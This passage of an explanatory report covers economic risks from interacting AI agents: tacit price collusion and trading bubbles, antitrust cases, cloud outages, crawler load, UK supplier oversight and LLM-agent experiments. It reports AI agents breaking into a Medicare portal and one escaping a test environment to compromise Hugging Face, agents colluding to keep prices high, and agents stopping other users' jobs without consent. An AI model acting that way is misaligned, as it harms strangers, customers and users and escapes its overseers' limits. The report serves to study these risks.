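Slow learning is less of an objection in financial markets. Calvano and colleagues point out that millions of rounds could take only days or hours there, although traders usually have less power over prices than shops do. Goldstein argues that experiments on programs carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because being in an experiment doesn't change how a program behaves. But real firms may use other algorithms and face many more competitors. Goldstein also acknowledges that researchers have no data on which traders use which programs.

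#### How planning agents can create a bubble

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, connects collusion with instability. It uses traders that can plan, meaning they estimate how today's trade will affect tomorrow's market. The market also contains feedback traders, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen. Other investors who might correct the price have limited money.

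Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $100 to $110. The planning traders buy heavily together, the feedback traders follow, and the price reaches $118. The planning traders then sell to the feedback traders, and the price falls to $110. Anyone who bought at $118 has lost $8 a share, mostly to the traders who started the rise.

Such a scheme is harder to sustain than a high shop price. Once the bubble is large, each planner gains by selling before the others do. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a planner that deviated from the scheme. In the simulations, the planners overcame both problems with rules that linked their trading to past prices, again without communicating. When feedback trading was strong, they created and exploited bubbles and made prices much more volatile.

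The feedback traders' losses also depend on their own rules. An AI wealth manager that automatically sells after a fall, like those in Kohli's simulation, could lose money when planning traders push a price down. An operator that copies a common, predictable selling rule may therefore let other firms' agents exploit it.

### Coordination without an agreement

Antitrust law mainly targets agreements between competitors. A seller that watches a rival's public price and decides not to undercut it generally breaks no law. According to Calvano and colleagues, authorities have tolerated tacit collusion partly because they thought it was very hard for people to achieve. Programs may achieve it more easily, and without emails or meetings that could serve as evidence.

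Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks a language model whether it would help sellers collude. GPT-4 answered them that it would not, although agents running on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiment. Several merchants could therefore act in good faith and still harm their customers. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, rejected ignorance as an excuse in a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote: "'The model did it' is not compliance."

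Some critics reject the word collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou, Goldstein and Ji report no agreement, communication or intent. People who trade at worse prices lose money whatever the behavior is called, but the absence of an agreement creates a legal difficulty. A court can order firms to end an agreement, but without one it would have to tell each firm how low to set its prices or how aggressively to trade.

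Testing the algorithms may be more practical. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's program and run it in a simulated copy of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. Bichler and colleagues' findings imply that such a test would need the firm's whole set-up, including the data its agent receives and how often it changes prices.

#### RealPage and the new state laws

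Authorities have more grounds to act when competitors share a supplier. In August 2024, the Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on their rents and leases, which the software used in its recommendations to all of them. Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to data weakens collusion, which supports the theory behind the case.

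In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents. It could still train its models on such data once the data was at least a year old. It accepted a court-appointed monitor but paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

Since December 2025, New York has barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids firms in all industries from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. Two petrol stations whose separate programs learn from public prices would probably fall outside both laws. Two shops whose agents run on the same language model might count as sharing an algorithm in California, but someone would still have to prove an agreement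 or coercion.

### Thousands of small losses

If a petrol station's margin is 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise in that margin adds about 2.2 cents a litre. A driver who buys 1,000 litres a year pays about €22 more, and 10,000 such drivers together pay over €220,000 more. No driver would go to court over €22, and most would never know they had paid extra.

American law partly solves this by letting buyers sue as a group and claim three times their losses, which makes small claims worth a lawyer's time. In 2025, landlords that had used RealPage's software agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle a tenants' lawsuit of this kind. Such cases depend on evidence of an agreement, so when programs coordinate on their own, the buyers usually bear the loss and the sellers keep the gain.

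A group claim also needs an estimate of the price that competition would have produced. In the experiments, researchers can calculate this price, which is $1.47. The German study estimates an average effect across many stations, which is less useful to a driver who wants to prove how much one station overcharged.

Garra's experiment suggests that damages could prevent much of the harm if the law allowed them. Suppose a seller overcharges by 45 cents a sale, has a one-in-three chance of being caught, and would then owe three times the overcharge. Its expected payment is 45 cents a sale, which cancels the gain. When Garra deducted expected damages from the agents' profits, prices came close to the competitive level under both instructions. A written warning to the agents had less effect. Adding a third seller that priced at random lowered prices the most, but somebody would have to finance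 that seller.

The damages deter sellers no matter who receives them. If the state kept the money, sellers would have the same reason to lower their prices, but drivers who had already overpaid would get nothing back.

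## Shared computing services: outages, overload and unpaid upkeep

AI agents that never interact may still depend on the same servers, security software and public websites. A provider that serves many firms can fail, heavy automated traffic can use up capacity that others pay for, and an agent can enter a system without permission. Of the cases described here, only the break-ins involved AI agents. Ordinary programs and equipment caused the outages, and much of the heavy traffic came from simple programs that collect data for AI companies.

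### When a common provider fails

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers. The update made the program try to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and the error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already disabled 8.5 million devices. Many of them crashed again whenever they restarted, so staff had to repair them one by one.

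The affected computers were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. It expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that, which would leave the companies to bear at least $4.3 billion. Many had policies with low limits or large deductibles, and some policies exclude the first hours of an outage.

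CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage cheaply by sending the update to a few computers first. If the company had noticed the crashes when the update had reached 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have failed. Knight Capital also skipped an inexpensive check, but it bore most of the cost of its mistake.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a conflict between automated programs that maintained the records directing requests to a widely used database. One program drew up plans for which servers should answer, and three copies of another installed the plans, so that the work could continue if one copy failed.

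One copy was running late with an old plan. When it started, it had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but a second copy had since installed a much newer plan and begun deleting old ones. The late copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second copy then deleted that old plan as out of date, which left the database's address pointing to no servers.

Customers could not reach the database for more than two and a half hours, and some other services took most of the day to recover. Parametrix put American companies' direct losses at $500 million to $650 million. This outage most resembles what researchers fear from groups of AI agents, because a delay in one program would have been harmless if not for what another program did. But the programs followed fixed rules, so Amazon's engineers could work out the exact sequence afterwards and block it. That might be harder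 with language-model agents.

A Google Cloud zone in London (a group of computers with its own power supply) failed at 7:08 a.m. on 20 October 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026). The outage lasted 7 hours and 52 minutes and affected 38 products, as EconoTimes reported in *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026). It disrupted several financial firms and public-sector websites.

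The zone had backup generators, but a control system misread a voltage signal and did not start them. *Google Cloud* (2026), an article in a German data-storage magazine, adds that overloaded fallback zones prolonged the disruption. Suppose a region has three equal zones, each using 70% of its capacity. If one fails and its work is split between the other two, each would need 105% of its capacity. To survive the loss of a zone, all three must normally leave a third of their capacity idle, and somebody has to pay for that. A customer that has paid for a plan to switch zones may also have to switch at the same moment as everyone else. Agents that manage servers could make such a rush faster, as in the fictional disaster from Schneier on Security.

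Power and cooling faults took a Google zone in the Netherlands offline for nearly 15 hours earlier in the year, according to ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites Google Cloud and Microsoft outages as examples of how trouble at one provider can affect many firms at once.

### Why customers bear most of the loss

Cloud providers usually compensate customers for outages with credits against future bills. Under AWS's standard terms, a customer can claim a credit of 10% of the month's charge if its database service works for between 99% and 99.99% of the month. The database failure of October 2025 lasted about 0.35% of the month. A shop that paid $2,000 for the service that month and lost $30,000 in sales could therefore claim $200.

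CrowdStrike's contracts also limited what it owed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, whose passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, and put its own losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta capped any liability in the single-digit millions. Delta sued, and in 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed its gross negligence claim to proceed.

Providers' bargaining power is only one reason for these caps. A cloud company sells to airlines and hobby websites from the same price list and can't easily tell how much each would lose in an outage. Without a cap, it would have to charge everyone more to cover the customers with the most at stake. Those customers can sometimes protect themselves more cheaply, for example by keeping a working copy of their service with a second provider. A provider also can't pay more than it has. The $5.4 billion that large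 American companies lost was well above CrowdStrike's revenue of about $3.1 billion for its previous financial year.

Providers still have a reason to invest, because they can lose future business after a failure. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value in two weeks, or roughly $30 billion, though technology shares generally were also falling. But the company kept about 97% of its subscription revenue, and the shares had recovered by early 2025. Replacing security software or moving to another cloud is expensive, so customers often stay with a provider that has failed them.

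The formula from the free-riding example can show how much this matters. Suppose a provider's customers would lose £10 billion a year without safeguards, and only the provider can pay for them.

| What a failure costs the provider, as a share of customers' losses | Spent on safeguards (£ million a year) | Customers' expected loss (£ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, from refunds alone | 9 | 1,000 |
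| 16%, from refunds and lost business | 39 | 250 |
| 100%, from full liability | 99 | 100 |

In this example, the provider's fear of losing customers prevents three quarters of the losses that would occur if refunds were its only incentive to prevent them. It prevents fewer losses when customers find it harder to leave.

### Crawlers and the cost of free websites

A crawler is a program that visits web pages, usually by following links, and copies them. AI companies use crawlers to collect training data and to find up-to-date answers for their users. Most crawlers don't plan, so they are not AI agents, but they place the same kind of load on a website as an agent that reads many pages.

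The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used for downloading images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, and attributed the growth largely to crawlers. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive requests, so a bot's page view was roughly three and a half times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps in data centres near them. Crawlers also read obscure pages in bulk, which Wikimedia has to serve from its main data centres, and this costs more.

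Crawler traffic also uses up spare capacity. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people streamed a long video of one of his debates from Wikimedia's servers. Network traffic doubled, and pages loaded slowly for some readers for about an hour. Wikimedia had handled such surges before, but crawlers had since raised its normal traffic, leaving less capacity to absorb this one.

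Donors pay most of Wikimedia's bills, although some AI companies now pay for high-volume access. The foundation spends about $3 million a year on internet hosting and more than $100 million on staff, so the time its engineers spend blocking crawlers may cost more than the bandwidth the crawlers use.

Smaller projects are less able to absorb the expense. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, found that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of files in May 2024, which cost it more than $5,000. It reported the fault to the crawler's owner and asked to be reimbursed. Blocking AI crawlers cut its daily traffic by 75% and saved about $1,500 a month. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in 2025 that in some weeks he spent between a fifth and all of his time dealing with crawlers.

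A crawler's operator saves programming effort by fetching the same page repeatedly, and the website's owner pays to serve each copy. Some projects now make a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it can load a page. Each puzzle takes little computation, but a crawler that loads a million pages has to do enough of it that part of the cost moves back to its operator. The puzzles also make ordinary readers wait, especially those with slow phones. AI agents could add to the load, since an agent researching a question may open dozens of pages where a person would open three.

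### Agents that enter systems without permission

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent, which had been assigned to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

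OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching records of billions of agent runs. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until 10 September, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

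OpenAI reported that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or personal information, so the main known cost was the investigation. OpenAI paid for the search that uncovered the breach and offered to brief the agency. Services Australia staff checked the flaw, investigated it overnight and strengthened the system, and the government then set up a taskforce and a rapid review. Australian taxpayers fund that work. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems were also potentially compromised, so more than one portal had to be checked.

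Some of this expense might have come anyway, because the portal had a flaw that a criminal could have used. But OpenAI caused the delay, and the agency could not repair the flaw until it knew about it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*).

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in by another of its agents. According to the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, the agent escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

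These incidents are direct evidence that AI agents can harm strangers while working on a task that didn't require it. They don't show how often agents sold to the public would do so, because the Medicare agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Responsibility was also unusually easy to establish, because OpenAI had developed and operated the agent and kept the records. If a small firm's agent had broken in, perhaps nobody would have investigated. Like the café owner, a stranger whose system an agent enters has no contract to claim under.

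### The UK's critical third parties regime

Britain has given its financial regulators direct oversight of some suppliers whose failure could disrupt many firms. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party only if it believes that a failure in the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) explains that the Treasury must consider how important the services are, and how many and what types of firms use them. One reason the guidance gives for the regime is that no single firm can adequately manage the risk from such a supplier.

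The Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies as critical third parties from 13 July 2026. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system.

Designated suppliers must manage the risks to those services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They must also test how they would cope with severe disruption and rehearse their response. The law firm Linklaters (2026) notes that they must submit a yearly self-assessment, and regulators can also require a report from an outside expert. These duties concern prevention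 and information, so a bank that loses money in an outage still depends on its contract for compensation. The bank also remains responsible for managing the risks from its suppliers.

Google's London zone failed three months after the designation took effect. That is too soon to judge the regime, but a faulty generator control is the kind of weakness its testing ought to find.

The regulators have not yet decided who will pay for the oversight. They normally recover their costs through fees on the firms they regulate, and they are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to charge for it, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). They have asked suppliers for data on their income from the services concerned. If suppliers pay the fees, they will probably pass part of them on to banks and their customers through higher prices.

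#### What the regime leaves out

In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the regime "would only partially address" some risks from frontier AI (the most advanced models). The committee did not explain why, but its other findings and the regime's design suggest several reasons.

The regime deals with services that fail, but AI agents can cause harm while every service is working. The committee warned that many agents responding alike to the same news could speed up bank withdrawals, even though each is doing what its user wants. An agent can also break into a stranger's system, as OpenAI's did, without any interruption to its provider's service.

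Some AI has no central provider to oversee. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and criminals can remove the safeguards. Other agents work for consumers, so their suppliers may have no contract with the consumers' banks. Some banks have restricted such agents' access to customers' accounts.

None of the nine designated suppliers is mainly a developer of AI models, although Google and Microsoft sell access to models through their clouds. In January 2026, a committee of MPs had called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its services threatened financial stability. According to the November record, the use of agents in the most important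 financial functions is limited, so there may not yet be much of a case for designating one.

Designation would be most useful if many firms ran their agents on one model. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, warns that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once. If a provider found that its model was breaking into other people's systems, switching it off would protect those systems but also stop its customers' agents. Regulators could require the provider to rehearse such a shutdown and require banks to have a way of working without the model.

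## Experiments with language-model agents: runs, herding and shared resources

Researchers have put language-model agents in simulated banks, markets, clinics and software teams to learn how they behave when each agent's choice affects the others. The experiments show how a group of agents can fail even though each member acts sensibly. But the researchers chose the conditions, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real markets would fail this way.

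### Bank runs among language models

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) introduces a test called FRAIL, with three situations in which each agent's caution can harm them all. In a bank run, fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to withdraw their money. In debt rollover, eight lenders decide, as their loans fall due, whether to demand repayment or wait. In crowdfunding, fifteen backers decide whether to support a project that needs fourteen pledges. The researchers tested seven models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1. In each run, one model played every part, and the researchers repeated each combination five times.

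Caution is dangerous because the bank can fail if too many depositors withdraw early. Suppose each depositor has put in £100. A depositor who withdraws gets £100, and one who stays to the end gets £111.40 if the bank survives. The bank has only about £112 in cash, so it meets most withdrawals by selling long-term assets early, getting 85p for assets that would pay £1.13 at the end. Raising £100 this way uses up assets that would have paid £133 but cancels a debt of only £111.40. After about £850 of withdrawals, the bank can't cover its remaining debts and fails, and each depositor who stayed gets at most £84. Staying is therefore worthwhile only for a depositor who thinks the bank has at least a roughly 60% chance of surviving.

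The bank failed in 77% of runs and the borrower in 83%, although both would have survived if everyone had waited. Crowdfunding failed in only 23% of runs, because a backer who hesitates doesn't destroy anything. Four of the seven models caused the bank to fail every time. DeepSeek's model never did, but it caused the borrower to fail every time, so a model's behavior in one situation doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

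The bank-run figure may exaggerate the danger. Each agent reported a percentage chance of withdrawing, and the software drew the outcome at random, so agents did not choose directly between staying and leaving. If all fifteen had reported 20% in every round, which sounds like a decision to stay, about nine would have left after four rounds and the bank would have failed. The depositors' prompt also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals might be a sign of risk. But the agents did become alarmed, as their average reported chance rose towards 53%, and the borrower failed even more often, though the lenders' prompt had no such reminder.

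### Why promises have to come early

Fu and colleagues then let agents make three kinds of promises, which the software enforced. With paid commitments, the bank, borrower or founder offered participants money to stay. With central agreements, the same party asked them to promise to stay but offered no money, and anyone who signed could leave after giving one round's notice. With coalitions, participants organised themselves, saw how much the members had committed and could vote to announce the total to outsiders.

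| Successful runs out of 35 | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Paid commitments | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| Central agreements | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Coalitions | 26 | 20 | 30 |

Payment had drawbacks as well as benefits because the bank had to fund it. Promising an extra £5 to each of its fifteen depositors would add £75 to what it owed, about half its safety margin. On average, paid commitments left the bank, borrower or founder no better off than making no promises, while both unpaid versions nearly doubled its payoff.

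Late promises fail because they can't undo sales the bank has already made. The bank can process up to £375 of withdrawals a round, so it can fail as early as round three, before a promise made in round four could help. Depositors also see figures that are a round old, so they react to withdrawals a round late. Of the 29 failed borrowers, 26 failed before their first assets paid out in round four.

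When agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when the share was 10% or less. Some of that gap comes from counting runs without any promises as 0% committed. But among runs of the bank scenario where agents could make promises, success still rose from 58% with the least early commitment to 91% with the most. A model inclined to stay will probably also commit early, so these figures don't prove that early commitment caused the success. The promises also came with more recent information, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

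The same mechanism worked very differently from model to model. Coalitions raised Claude Sonnet 5's bank-run successes from none to five out of five but did not help GPT-5.6-terra. Sonnet 5's crowdfunding projects launched every time with payments and never without them. Fu and colleagues attribute such differences to how the agents used the mechanisms, but did not test this further. A likely reason is that joining was voluntary and all the participants ran on one model. If that model tends to wait for others, all fifteen wait, and there is no growing total to encourage them to join. Chance also matters with five runs each, but it is unlikely to explain a change from none to five.

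### Learners that panic and reasoners that disagree

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI investor in a simulated fund. One kind used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in many of the pricing experiments, and the other used the language model DeepSeek-R1. The fund had 50 investors with £1 each, 30 of whom could withdraw early.

The fund has to sell £1.25 of assets to pay out £1. Suppose its investments will turn each £1 into £1.20. An investor who withdraws always gets £1. One who stays gets £1.20 if nobody withdraws, but 79p if the other 29 do. Each investor therefore does best by doing what the others do.

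Both kinds of agent withdrew when the investments would lose money and stayed when the return was very high. At returns in between, the Q-learning agents moved together, all leaving if each £1 would become less than about £1.12 and all staying if it would become more. The language-model agents split, although they had identical prompts and a setting that minimised randomness. In their written reasoning, some expected the rest to stay, while others prepared for the worst or assumed that each investor was equally likely to stay or go.

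A split may be more harmful than it looks, because each agent in this fund decided only once. In FRAIL, withdrawals in one round became bad news in the next, so a partial withdrawal could grow into a run.

The researchers then replaced the certain £1.20 for staying with a 60% chance of £2 and a 40% chance of nothing, which has the same average. The language-model agents worked out the average and behaved as before, but the Q-learning agents withdrew far too often. Q-learning agents give the latest result 10% of the weight when they update an estimate, so an agent that values staying at £1.20 lowers that to £1.08 after one loss and to 97p after a second, less than the £1 from withdrawing. Like the trading programs that gave up large trades after bad luck, it then rarely tries the better choice again.

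When each investor got a slightly different estimate of the return, the language-model agents agreed more. They withdrew below a threshold close to the one in economic theory, which is about £1.14 with these figures. Some needless runs remained, because agents withdrew when £1 would become more than £1 but less than the threshold, although everyone would have done better by staying. In *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025), Kazinnik called language models the safer choice for stability but said they made group behaviour harder to predict.

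### Less herding, but the same mistake at once

Traders herd when they ignore what they know and copy others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested four language models in an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. The asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time.

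In the simplest version, the price starts at 50 and rises to 70 if the first trader buys, because a purchase suggests a favourable hint. If the second trader's hint is unfavourable, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average, so she should sell at 70. If she buys because the first trader did, she is herding.

The models traded on their hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They ignored their hints, making the same trade whatever the hint, in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did ignore their hints, they mostly traded against the crowd. They sometimes relied on their hints too much. In a version where the price adjusted slowly, copying could be profitable, but the models were reluctant to copy even when they were told this in the prompt.

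This result is compatible with the fear that AI agents will all sell together. Each trader in the experiment had a separate hint, so all eight would almost never be wrong at once. If they all followed one report that is right 70% of the time, they would all be wrong together 30% of the time, even without copying each other. Hansen and Lee deliberately excluded this monoculture risk from their study.

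In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave sixteen agents one computing job each. One server could handle six jobs a round and the other two. When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all sixteen chose the larger server. The ten it turned away all tried the smaller server in the next round, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to the larger one. Only eight jobs were complete after two rounds, although a sensible split would have finished all sixteen. The agents finished sooner when they could not see the request counts.

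In another test, the larger server had just recovered from a failure, and nine agents still had jobs to finish. They saw a correct record of a successful request there. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 all chose that server in every run, so three jobs failed while the other server stood idle. Any one agent could have guaranteed that its job finished by choosing the idle server, instead of having a two-in-three chance. The investors in Anand and colleagues' fund had split because their prompt left the best choice open, but here the record led every agent to the same server.

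All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused. Giving each agent in a group a different number, without explaining its purpose, spread out the requests and increased the number of jobs completed in two of the models. Assigning the numbers costs almost nothing, but it works only if they differ across the whole group. When the agents belong to different operators, the server's owner can ensure this more easily than any of the operators can.

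### One agent for each user

People with their own agents often have to share a resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served one user with a single agent that served everybody. It tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings, though not every model ran every scenario. In one setting, the agents of four to sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers' agents competed to get code approved before a deadline. In a third, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a full clinic.

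| Average score, % | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code approval | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Urgent appointments | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the first two settings, the score is the value of completed work as a share of the best possible value. In the clinic, the score is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out. The separate agents in the table could send each other messages. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget scored 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

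The proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen. This resembles free riding, but the agents were not saving any money by waiting. Paliskara and colleagues think that no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding an agent to lead the team helped at every team size.

Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more value in total, but the users whose jobs were stopped were worse off. A score for the whole group can therefore hide a loss that one person bears for everyone else's benefit.

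The fourth setting involved shared food orders and bookings. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent followed it about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly every run, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often acted before the message reached it. The researchers reran failed attempts with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the check.

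Some gaps had causes other than the difficulty of coordinating. In the clinic, better instructions about urgent bookings raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent scored without those instructions. A user could write such instructions alone, but only the ordering platform could impose the check on unread messages. Having everyone use a single agent would be even harder to arrange, because competing firms would have to show it their plans.

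### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Agents can neglect safety even when they all work for one operator. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because even a perfect system that caught 27 of the 28 cases among 100 patients would cost an average of $1,445 a patient. The experiment tested which goal the agents would give up.

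Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Operators therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a team safer.

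A manager agent had divided the work among eight others, and each tended to stay within its own part. Teams were less likely to test the complete system, notice patients being harmed or try to fix the problem. Statistically, these three differences explained 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though they explained much less on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the human tendency to leave a problem to someone else.

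Reviews and group chats did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. The operator in this experiment could have made both changes alone, so the failure was not an externality between operators. As the Knight Capital case also shows, an operator can have every reason to prevent a failure and still organise the work badly.

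### Mediators, contracts and courts

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested which rules protect a market against cheats. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each made one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost one point for each unit it made and gained three for each unit of a needed good it used. It could cheat by accepting a trade, taking the goods and delivering nothing. From round 51, the researchers added agents that always cheated, until there were sixteen of them.

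| Rule added to ordinary messages | Points per honest agent over 200 rounds |
|---|---|
| A free mediator completes the trade if both sides ask | 1,556 |
| Agents may drop trading partners and find new ones | 1,352 |
| An automatic regulator fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| No added rule | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty | 1,130 |
| A public reputation score | 1,105 |
| A court that charges a fee to complain | 852 |
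| Agents may pay to punish others | 685 |

Preventing cheating worked better than punishing it. The court charged victims one point to complain and awarded them three if the complaint succeeded. Contracts discouraged agents from trading, cutting completed trades to less than a quarter of the number with no added rule. The mediator charged nothing, but in a real market somebody would have to pay to run it.

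Ng and Shen blame the poor result of private punishment on agents leaving others to do the punishing. That can't be the whole explanation, because a market where nobody punished anyone should have done about as well as one with no added rule. Punishment also destroys value directly, since each point an agent spends on it takes three from the target. Scores were already 41% lower in the first 50 rounds, before any of the added cheats arrived.

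The smaller differences in the table are less certain because the researchers ran each rule only once. They later replaced the simple cheats with agents told to sabotage the mediated market. The first version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' scores by 14%, and the strongest later version lowered them by 13%. If chance caused much of the 14% rise, it could also explain the mediator's 15% lead over changing partners.

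### What carries over to real markets

A few words in a prompt can change these results. Ng and Shen told their agents that they had no obligation to cooperate, an instruction few real operators would write. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours so that red stood for good news and green for bad, the models rarely made the rational trade, although the instructions explained what the colours meant. Real agents will have prompts from many operators, which could make them act less alike, unless most operators copy the same template.

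The lack of real money is a weaker objection to these experiments than to experiments with people, who may be careless with small sums, because a language model has no money of its own in a real market either. But a real agent's operator does have money at stake, and can set limits, step in or replace an agent that loses money. The experiments mostly leave out operators, as well as the deposit insurance that gives many real depositors little reason to run.

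The models' training data may also have included descriptions of these games. The bank run in FRAIL follows a well-known model from 1983, and Hansen and Lee repeated a published experiment. Anand and colleagues argue that their agents were not repeating a memorized solution, because they disagreed with one another. But textbooks describe both possible outcomes of such a game, so agents relying on memorized text could also disagree. Their better evidence is that the results were similar when they removed the financial story from the prompt.

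The herding finding most needs retesting with current models, because Hansen and Lee used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are now several generations old. The evidence of group failure is more recent. In FRAIL, both GPT-5.6 models brought down the bank and the borrower in every run without promises, and in Ezaki and colleagues' tests, agents running on newer models crowded onto one server. However, the newer experiments lack variety because they usually give every agent in a group the same model.

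Central banks are building a simulation closer to a real market. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will compare fund managers that run on language models with others that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. It will also study behaviour under stress and test ways to change it, according to the project's poster. BIS plans to publish a working prototype and a report, but had released no results when it last updated the project description on 4 June.

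## How much freedom financial agents have now: surveys and supervisors' reports

In most of the experiments, agents decided for themselves when to withdraw money or where to send a job. How far real markets face similar dangers today depends on how many firms let agents make such decisions. The best evidence for Britain is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 26 October 2026. Most of the firms that answered its detailed questions use agents, but very few let them act freely or expect to let them trade.

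### What British firms report

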